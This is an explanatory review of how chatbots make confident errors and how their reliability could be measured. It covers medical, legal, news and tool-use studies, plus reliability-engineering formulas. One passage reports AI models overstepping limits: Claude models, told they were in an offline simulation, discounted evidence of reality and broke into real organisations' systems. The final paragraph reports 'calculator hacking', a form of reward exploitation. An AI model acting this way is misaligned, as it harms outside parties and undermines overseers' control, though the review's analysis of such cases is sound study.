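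This demonstration can't supply an error rate because the researchers chose the cases to expose the problem. They also scored the replies on the same four steps that their instruction told the models to follow. Early advice is not always harmful, since sipping water while answering questions is reasonable for most people who are vomiting. In a related task, patients announced a risky plan, such as going to sleep despite symptoms of ketoacidosis. The models corrected the plan in eight of nine conversations without the instruction and in all nine with it.

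If a patient's first description is misleading, details given later may not correct a chatbot's answer. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, consistently changed the models' ratings of urgency, but removing later parts made almost no difference. On 50 simulated conversations, where the models and three clinicians could decide when they had heard enough, the best model's agreement with the correct ratings was 0.295 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each clinician scored at least 0.887. The models did much better with complete written records (0.59 to 0.70), so most of the difficulty seems to come from using information from a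 conversation.

There is also some evidence on whether chatbots' answers show any doubt, which the Oxford trial did not examine. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 consultations about headaches, again with simulated patients. When the models received only 20% of the patient's history, they recognised that they could not yet decide in 13.8% of cases, compared with 5.2% when they had the full history. They did not consider a wider range of diagnoses when they had less information. Some of the paper's authors work for a company, Atman Labs.

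### Studies with real patients

The results with real patients are more favourable. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026), AMIE, a system developed by Google, took patients' histories before urgent-care appointments at an American academic hospital. Doctors watched every conversation live and never needed to stop one. However, Sivanathan and colleagues point out that clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies among the 100 patients. Each patient also had a single main complaint, used a computer and had an appointment with a clinician. The study could not show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in someone deciding whether to seek care.

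Sivanathan and colleagues also describe a larger study, in which an autonomous system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations where the system's confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest. The system's confidence was evidently a useful guide to whether its diagnosis would match the clinician's, and a product could use it to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. But the study excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis, who are probably the hardest to advise.

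A more recent trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), took place inside the Google Health app. Participants preparing for a medical appointment chatted with one of three versions of an assistant, which differed only in their instructions. This is closer to everyday use than a written scenario, but the participants had already decided to see a clinician. None of these studies uses a newer model to repeat the Oxford comparison between a chatbot and people's usual sources.

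### Harm to patients

Wrong health advice is much easier to count than the injuries it may cause. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete, open-ended questions like those people ask when trying to diagnose themselves. Expert and non-expert raters both judged only 31% of the 94 answers correct. The review notes that the experiment did not measure actual misdiagnoses or delays in treatment, so it shows only that the answers could mislead.

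England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, has warned that family doctors increasingly have to begin appointments by "undoing" wrong information from AI, according to Pulse Today. His account is good evidence that patients bring such errors to their doctors, but it doesn't show how often. It also leaves out people who never made an appointment, either because the chatbot's advice was sound or because it was falsely reassuring.

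Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where an AI system advised clinicians. The system made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of consultations, and clinicians adopted the advice fully or in part in 59% of those, or about 4.6% of all consultations. Yet follow-up found no patient who had been harmed as a result. Patients often recover despite poor advice, and a clinician may still catch the worst of it. The result may not apply to people who consult a chatbot at home, because they have no clinician to check the advice.

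A report of a single injured patient can show that a type of harm occurs and how it happened. Estimating how often it occurs also requires knowing how many people asked similar questions, and blaming the chatbot requires some idea of what the patient would have done without it. Over half of the Oxford control group's choices of care were wrong too, so some people harmed after following a chatbot's advice would have made the same mistake with a search engine.

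Serious harm could also affect many people yet be too rare for a trial to detect. If one in 100,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day came to serious harm as a result, that would be 400 people a day. The Oxford trial collected 1,800 cases from people using chatbots, and a trial of that size with real patients would have about a 2% chance of including even one person who was seriously harmed.

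## Where else do confident errors cause harm?

Some of the best evidence of confident errors with real consequences comes from law, because judges who find an invented case in a filing often write about it, whereas patients who follow bad advice from a chatbot seldom leave a record. Researchers have also tested chatbots on questions about the news and on requests to operate other software. In all three settings, an error does harm only if the people or programs that could stop it fail to do so.

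### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Hicks calls the fake citation the best-known of AI's legal mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of similar cases since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves.

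The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored without comment. Its coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A separate British tracker, which the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

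A British judgment from the same month concerns an invented case that a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited when deciding whether to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Her written record of the decision, dated 21 April, referred to the nonexistent case three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the boy's lawyers found the mistake only after the CPS sent them the record on 7 October. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the false citation came from an AI response during an internet search. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) points out that the CPS had already put at least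 one other fictitious case before the court.

A search for the citation would have exposed this error in April. Two prosecutors could have looked, but only the opposing lawyers did, because they had a strong reason to test every line.

Sometimes invented cases reach a court's own decision. For *Payne v. State*, decided in May 2026, Charlotin's database attributes two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones to both the prosecutor and the judge. Georgia's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back. The penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court and 12 hours of legal training. In April, a Québec court annulled an arbitration award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

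Most penalties are milder. In the database's entries from April and May 2026, people representing themselves usually received a warning, and lawyers who had to pay mostly paid between $1,000 and about $8,000. Fake citations also burden people who did nothing wrong. Judges complain that the citations distract them from the merits of their cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

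### How the lawyers had asked and checked

Courts rarely seem to learn what people typed into the AI tool. For most of those spring entries, the database lists the tool only as "implied", so the court may not have known which tool produced the error, let alone how the person phrased the request. Nobody can tell from these records how many false citations began with a vague or leading question.

Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that one of State Farm's outside lawyers used an AI tool that she believed was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions. She also believed the tool had checked the citations for her. She was wrong on both points, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings.

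Checking that the cited cases existed would not have caught the errors in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). A lawyer cited real decisions but included quotations that did not appear in them. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the decisions in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so he probably knew the risk.

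Lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed hallucinated material were most often using chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But specialist tools that retrieve legal documents before answering also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put these tools' hallucination rate at 17% to 33%. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. Such a check can catch a case that does not exist, but someone has to read the decision to catch a false account of a real case.

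The number of new cases per quarter in Charlotin's database seems to be falling. It lists 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases from recent quarters. The database had about 712 cases in late December 2025, and the 2026 figures imply that about 940 of the current total date from before this year, so he appears to have added more than 200 of those later.

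### Assistants and the news

No opposing lawyer or judge checks an AI assistant's news answers for errors. The main evidence on how often AI news answers mislead comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

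They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The table shows the results for each assistant.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant issue with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% figure includes answers that were not false but lacked a source or context, because a significant issue was anything that could materially mislead the reader. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20% of the answers. The four assistants had similar rates of these problems, from 18% to 22%, and Gemini's poor result came from problems with its sources.

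Asking chatbots to use one broadcaster's material may have added to the problems with sources, and few people ask questions that way. The judges were also journalists at organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences and want regulators to act. That doesn't make their ratings wrong, but they didn't rate answers or articles written by people for comparison, so it is hard to know how many faults they would have found in those.

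The assistants had a good deal of trouble with short, ordinary questions when the facts were changing. Excluding problems with sources, 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Someone who asks "Who is the Pope?" means the current Pope and sees no need to add the date. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him in some of their answers. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

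### Wording and tone in the news study

A companion list of faults by Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, includes "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording, including sycophancy" and an over-confident tone. Their evidence on wording is thin, as they acknowledge, because the study did not focus on leading questions. In one of their examples, a Canadian broadcaster asked "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and ChatGPT replied that the targets were mainly Canada and Mexico. When a Belgian broadcaster asked, Perplexity said the target was mainly the European Union. These were different assistants, so the contrast can't show that the wording caused the difference.

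The evidence on confidence is better. Across all the questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, and it blamed this change for a rise in false answers.

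A confident error can also mislead a user who was right. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this "a misconception" and suggested that the user might have been thinking of science fiction films. Two astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini rejected a true premise, so the problem was not sycophancy. Training a model to challenge users more often could make this mistake more common, unless the model also gets better at distinguishing true premises from false ones.

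The assistants may have improved somewhat. Among answers the BBC rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this smaller drop could be due to chance, since there were only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

The EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although developers have since replaced the models. The same article reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news, and the EBU's own report gives 7% for the 2025 survey. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has started its own series of benchmark reports. The first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, addresses what its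 title calls a "confidence problem".

The consequences of wrong news answers are mostly undocumented. A reader could often catch the error by opening a source, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Those who do may find that the source doesn't support the answer. Perplexity wrongly answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law doesn't regulate it at all, and a couple might change their plans because of that. The study did not follow any readers to see whether such errors affected them. It does cite a survey in which 42% of adults said that errors in an AI summary would make them trust the original news source less, so broadcasters may also lose trust because of mistakes they did not make.

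### Values and names invented for software

Newer chatbots can also act on a request by calling a tool, which is another program such as a booking system or a map. The model has to supply the values, called parameters, that the tool needs. People leave these out of requests as readily as they leave details out of questions, for example by writing "Book a table for Friday" without giving the number of guests.

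The Phare study, which also tested confident users and requests for short answers, examined how models use tools. Le Jeune and colleagues gave 17 models requests and descriptions of invented tools, then used programs to check the calls. Some requests left out a value the tool needed, some included extra information, and some required the model to convert a value into another form. All three changes significantly lowered accuracy. Leaving out a value lowered it the most, because the models tended to make one up instead of withholding the call.

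An example from the conversion test shows how such an error could go unnoticed. A user asked for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, and the tool needed the town's coordinates. The model supplied a pair in the correct format, but they were for a point roughly 260 kilometres away. The tool could have rejected a blank field or an impossible latitude, but it could not check whether the coordinates matched the town the user meant. If the product showed only a list of restaurants, the user would have to recognise that the restaurants were in the wrong place. Showing the location on a map before the search would make the error much easier to notice.

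The tools were simulated, so nobody booked a wrong flight or sent money to the wrong account. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may ask clarifying questions more often. Still, the result is consistent with how models answer ordinary questions, where they also tend to fill in missing details without saying so.

Once an invented value enters a chain of programs, it becomes harder to find. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 ways that systems built on language models fail. When a prompt is incomplete, the model settles on one interpretation, and later steps build on it. Developers then often blame the model's reasoning, although the confusion began with the request. Fabricated information can also pass from one component to the next without triggering an error. The paper classifies these failures and explains how they happen, but it includes no new measurements,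 so it doesn't show how often they occur.

Vinay also notes that models invent names of software functions that look convincing but don't exist. Programmers usually notice these mistakes because the program stops with an error when it tries to use the function. Models also invent names of packages, the bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. If no package has the suggested name, the installation fails and the programmer notices the mistake. But if someone has published harmful code under that name, it installs without an error. Checking who published a package and how long it has existed offers some protection, but only before installation.

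A false premise can cause much more harm when a model can take actions. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A mistake had left the models connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. The false premise came from the testers' instructions, not from everyday phrasing, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

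### Who can catch the error, and who can undo it?

The settings differ in how much time anyone has to notice a mistake, and in what remains to be done once someone has.

| Error | Who can detect it | How soon it takes effect | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court case | Anyone who looks it up | Usually weeks or months later, when a court relies on it | Often, by a correction or an appeal |
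| Wrong news answer | A reader who checks another source | As soon as the reader believes it | Only if the reader learns the truth |
| Invented value in a tool call | The user, if the product shows the value | Within seconds | Easily for a search, perhaps not for a payment |
| Invented package name | The installer, if no such package exists | Within seconds | Not fully, if harmful code has already copied data |

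Thousands of invented cases have reached judges, although by these measures they should be the least dangerous of the four. They are easy to look up, and the legal process allows time to do so. Evidently, it isn't enough that someone could detect an error if they have no reason to look. The boy's lawyers had a reason, but the prosecutor's superior apparently saw no need to check. No opponent goes through the answer line by line for someone reading the news, or for a patient who decides to stay at home because a chatbot was reassuring.

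Speed matters most when nobody reviews the action. A wrong value in a restaurant search wastes a minute of the user's time, but the same mistake in a bank transfer could be expensive, even if the user spots it immediately. A product can reasonably require confirmation for payments but not for searches, even though the model is equally likely to invent a value in both.

### Counting errors and counting harm

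Only the legal records cover consequences for real people, and only some of them. Charlotin's database lists fines, suspensions and overturned orders, but not what clients lost when a court struck out their lawyer's brief. The news study counted errors in answers and Phare counted errors in simulated tool calls, but neither measured the harm from those errors.

Even with the legal count, we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. 2,000 bad filings would be 1% of 200,000 such filings, but 0.01% of 20 million. The count could also rise while AI became more accurate, because more people used it or more judges checked. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

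Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure the problem across millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid citations after generative AI became common, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective throughout, including before chatbots. People evidently make many citation errors themselves, though some are slips that still lead the reader to the right case.

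This counters the impression that fake cases have flooded the courts, but AI could still have added some. One chatbot-invented case for every 1,000 citations would have raised the defective share from 6.0% to about 6.1%, which would be very hard to see. The researchers also say that distinguishing hallucinations from human error on this scale is remarkably difficult.

The news study's 45% is a share of a known total, 2,709 answers, but broadcasters selected the 30 questions, many of them about fast-moving or disputed events. Someone who mostly asks chatbots about football fixtures would face a different error rate, as would someone who asks only about wars.

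## What would reliability engineering measure?

A language model's error rate depends on the questions people ask as well as on the model. Other software has the same problem, because a program can run for years without trouble for one customer and fail every week for another if they use different parts of it. For decades, software engineers have dealt with this by estimating how often a system fails for particular users under particular conditions. Zhao sets out how assessors could do the same for language models, and much of the work comes before testing.

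### A claim that someone could test

Testing the claim that a chatbot "is reliable" requires knowing who uses it and what would count as failing them. Zhao's example of a testable claim concerns a customer-support chatbot that reads a summary of the customer's account, answers questions about bills and can recommend passing a case to staff, but can't change the account.

| Part of the claim | Customer-support example |
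|---|---|
| Service | One fixed version, including the model, its instructions, the documents it searches and its filters |
| Users | The company's customers, with their usual mix of problems |
| Unit of use | One conversation about a disputed bill, ending in an answer, a handover to staff, abandonment or a limit on its length |
| Serious failure | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the problem is solved |
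| Oracle | Rules or a model's judgement, calibrated on cases that experts have reviewed |
| Requirement | 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure |

The 2.5% limit is hypothetical, but every row affects the result. A chatbot that hands over every dispute will pass if handovers count as successes, but counting them as failures penalises caution. The oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output counts as a failure, needs its own version number because a stricter marking guide can raise the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

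### From test results to a probability

Combining the operational profile, the probability distribution of requests and conditions in actual use, with the failures gives the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

where P(x) is the share of requests that are x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers developed this measure for equipment such as the protection systems in nuclear power stations, and in that field it counts only dangerous failures. A chatbot may answer the same request differently each time, so for a chatbot F(x) becomes the chance of failure.

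Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, published results that show how much the profile can matter. (Zhao is one of the authors.) They tested four models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. GPT-4o got 90.9% right on the first and 55.2% on the second. For users who bring 80% yes-or-no questions and 20% multiple-choice ones, its expected accuracy is

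0.8 × 90.9% + 0.2 × 55.2% = 83.8%

With the proportions reversed, it is 62.3%. The last two columns below apply the same calculation to all four models.

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 80/20 mix | 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 82.0% | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88.3% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% |

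GPT-4o is the best choice for someone who asks only yes-or-no questions, Sonnet 4.5 for the 80/20 mix and Haiku 3.5 for the 20/80 mix. The 55.2% figure is doubtful because the paper's discussion of its charts places GPT-4o above GPT-4o mini on RACE-H, which contradicts the published scores. The calculation method doesn't depend on that figure.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without any failure. If the tasks are independent, that is

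R(n) = (1 − PFD)ⁿ

When GPT-4o's accuracy on a single task is 83.8%, its chance of getting five in a row right is 41%, and when its accuracy is 62.3%, that chance is 9%. An accuracy that sounds respectable for one answer can therefore mean that most users see a mistake within a week.

Their method, HIP-LLM, also estimates how sure an assessor can be. It is Bayesian, which means the assessor starts with a belief about the model's reliability and updates it with test results. Results on one kind of programming task inform the estimate for another kind, but not the estimate for reading comprehension. Assessors who can't justify a single starting belief can enter a range of them and get a range of estimates back. In simulations, that range narrowed with more tests.

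### One request, many wordings

A profile that lists "disputes a charge" as one request leaves out how people phrase it. A calculator can ignore extra spaces in a sum, but a language model may respond differently to two messages that ask for the same thing. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution, K, for the wordings that a particular group of users gives to each request:

PFD = Σ P(d) × [ Σ K(w | d) × F(w) ]

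Here d is a request, w is one wording of it, and K(w | d) is the share of messages making request d that use wording w. The bracketed term is the chance of failing request d, averaged over its wordings. One minus that chance is the request's local probabilistic robustness.

Suppose that 90% of requests ask about the status of a refund, and the chatbot fails 0.5% of these however they are phrased. The other 10% dispute a charge, and the chatbot fails 1% of these when the message is clear and 8% when it is hurried. If 30% of customers write hurried messages, the chance of failing a dispute is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8% = 3.1%, and the overall PFD is 0.76%. For a group in which 80% write hurried messages, the overall PFD is 1.11%. A test that used only clear messages would give 0.55%, about half the second group's rate.

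Estimating K is difficult because an assessor has to establish that each wording leaves the request unchanged and find out how often people use it. A program that generates paraphrases can't provide that frequency. If the test messages are a random sample of what customers actually typed, they already contain slips and omissions in the right proportions, so adjusting for wording again would count the same variation twice.

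### Does a clarification request count as a failure?

Sadi and colleagues removed the main referent from factual questions. The models asked for clarification or otherwise abstained on about a third of the incomplete questions, so the results support opposite conclusions depending on how failure is defined.

| What counts as a failure | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
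| Anything except a correct answer | 40.1% | 68.2% |

When users left out the most important word, the service became slightly more reliable by the first definition and much less reliable by the second. An assessor could instead count a clarification request as a fraction of a failure, since it takes some of the user's time. On these figures, leaving out that word makes the service worse if a clarification request is more than about an eighth as bad as a wrong answer.

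It also matters whether a test scores single replies or whole conversations. Sadi and colleagues scored single replies, but a user who gets a clarifying question can answer it. If all of these users supplied the missing referent and the models then did as well as they did on the full questions, correct answers would rise from 31.8% to 52.0% of conversations, and wrong ones from 34.5% to 47.5%. The missing referent would then have increased wrong answers, even by the lenient definition. That assumption is probably too simple, because the models may have asked about the harder questions, but the estimate shows how much scoring only the first reply can leave out.

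### Hunting for faults and estimating rates

Most tests described so far used questions that researchers chose because they expected them to cause errors. Zhao calls this debug testing and compares it to driving practice, where an instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong. Acceptance testing is more like the driving exam. Testers treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether the evidence supports a claim about how often it will fail.

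The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. In Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

Unusual phrasing may work the same way. If hardly anyone writes in the format on which LLaMA-2-13B did worst, that weakness could be a 5,000-year fault. Leaving the year or country out of a question is a less dramatic problem, but it may come up every day. Experiments that compare wordings show that a fault exists, but only usage data can show whether it is rare or common.

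One set of tests can serve both purposes if the assessor corrects for the way the questions were chosen. Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 1% of real requests but half of a 1,000-question test. The chatbot fails 10 of the 500 dose questions (2%) and 5 of the other 500 (1%). The raw failure rate is 1.5%, but weighting each group by its real share gives 1.01%. This works only if the real shares are known, and it can't make up for kinds of request missing from the test.

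### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

The difference between these two kinds of test was central to a public argument in 2026 about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The New York Times had asked the AI start-up Oumi to measure their accuracy. *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times's April report, gives the results for 4,326 searches. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

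The questions came from OpenAI's SimpleQA. A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Google also objected that some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong and that one AI system had graded another.

Google's objection about real searches is sound, but the 91% accuracy figure for Overviews could be too high as well as too low. According to Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, OpenAI accepted a question only if it made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, which probably makes the set harder than ordinary searches. But each question also had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, which excludes many of the vague questions and changing facts that cause trouble in everyday use. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that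 Google's point was "somewhat valid" and that outside evaluations were still crucial.

Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a smaller version of SimpleQA, whose answers Google had checked, are within about 3% of their scores on the original. This addresses the complaint about wrong reference answers but not the one about representativeness, because the checked questions come from the same set.

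The newspaper's most striking number, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, depends heavily on the profile. It comes from applying the 9% error rate to more than five trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an Overview and that Overviews are wrong as often as they were on SimpleQA. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches, run between March and April 2026, produced an Overview. At that rate, five trillion searches a year would produce about 7 million wrong answers an hour, if the 9% error rate from SimpleQA still applied.

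Phrasing strongly affected whether an Overview appeared. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches that began with a question word such as "how", "what" or "is", compared with 9.5% of other searches. Questions made up about 8% of all the searches but 36% of those with an Overview. So even Google's full record of searches would be the wrong profile for Overviews unless it were limited to the searches that trigger them.

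Xu and colleagues split Overviews from real searches into 98,020 claims and checked each one against the pages it cited, but they didn't measure accuracy. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For most of these (7.0% of all claims), the pages didn't mention the point, and for the rest they contradicted the claim or disagreed with one another. Oumi had found that 33% of claims lacked support. The gap may come partly from the difference in questions, but Oumi also compared each claim with the short passages that Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the full pages.

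Trending searches aren't typical searches either. Sport accounted for 51% of them and health for 0.5%. Only 278 searches were about health, and 74 of those produced an Overview. The 11.0% is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone looks up a symptom. Google could settle much of this by testing a random sample of its own searches and publishing the results.

### How many conversations does a claim need?

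Suppose that an assessor does have a representative sample and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. If the true rate were exactly 2.5%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations would be 0.975ⁿ. The assessor needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.975) = 118.3

So supporting the claim requires 119 conversations without a serious failure. If one failure occurs, the assessor needs 188 conversations in total, provided the plan allowed for one failure from the start. Stricter limits require far more conversations.

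| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

A service well within the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true rate of serious failures is 1%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without one. In practice, an assessor would run a larger test and allow some failures. Zhao gives the example of a service with an estimated rate of 1.8% and an upper confidence bound of 2.9%. (Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give roughly these numbers.) The estimate is below the 2.5% limit but the upper bound is above it, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the service, though it doesn't prove the service unacceptable either.

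These calculations require independent conversations, which real ones often aren't. If the chatbot retrieves an outdated policy document, everyone who asks about that policy on the same day may get the same wrong answer. One customer may also return ten times about the same bill. A common approximation multiplies the number of conversations by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of conversations in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten conversations per customer, the requirement grows quickly.

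| Correlation within each customer's conversations | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 119 |
| 0.1 | 227 |
| 0.5 | 655 |
| 1 | 1,190 |

In the last row, a customer's ten conversations either all succeed or all fail, so they provide no more evidence than one, and the assessor needs 119 different customers. The middle rows are rougher estimates, because the requirement for a failure-free test depends on how failures cluster and could be much lower. A test without failures can't show how correlated the conversations are, so the assessor has to justify the assumed correlation with other evidence.

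Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters for HIP-LLM, which assumes that every task starts in a new chat. They asked a model 300 BoolQ questions in one long session, then recalculated reliability with success rates of 91.5%, 94.0% and 94.5% to represent growing dependence. The results shifted smoothly, and the researchers concluded that the method was fairly robust. But a higher success rate is not the same as correlation between outcomes, and the experiment did not test the main danger of correlation, which is that the assessor becomes too confident in the estimate.

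### When the judge is wrong

Large tests usually rely on a language model as the oracle, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies. Besides their bias towards longer answers, model judges may favour answers in a certain position or answers like their own. Even a judge without such biases can distort the measured rate badly if failures are rare:

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

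where s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If 2% of conversations really fail, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, the measured rate is 4.7%. Over 60% of the flagged conversations are false alarms, and a service that meets the 2.5% limit appears to miss it by a wide margin.

An assessor who knows s and f can rearrange the formula to calculate the true rate. To estimate them, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions, and small samples leave a lot of doubt. Even 25 independent checks without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. Oumi checked its hallucination judge by hand on 25 accurate Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Each Overview contains several claims, so this covered more than 25 decisions, but claims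 from the same Overview aren't independent. Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of their judge's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and the reviewers agreed with 98.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, as the mislabelled clarification requests in the study by Sadi and colleagues showed. Zhao recommends checking judges against audited reference cases and including the remaining uncertainty about them in the final confidence bound.

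### Do developers test on real traffic?

At least one large developer, OpenAI, has a way to estimate, before it releases a model, how often the model will misbehave in use. Its researchers published the method in July 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers repeat the check on real conversations to see how accurate the predictions were. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

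The study also compared representative testing with fault-finding. OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the representative sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts, which is close to chance. Both percentages could come from as few as 13 comparisons, so the exact gap is uncertain, but reliability engineers would expect this result.

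The sample was less useful for predicting the rates themselves. Most predictions for three of the releases were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were about as accurate overall as assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

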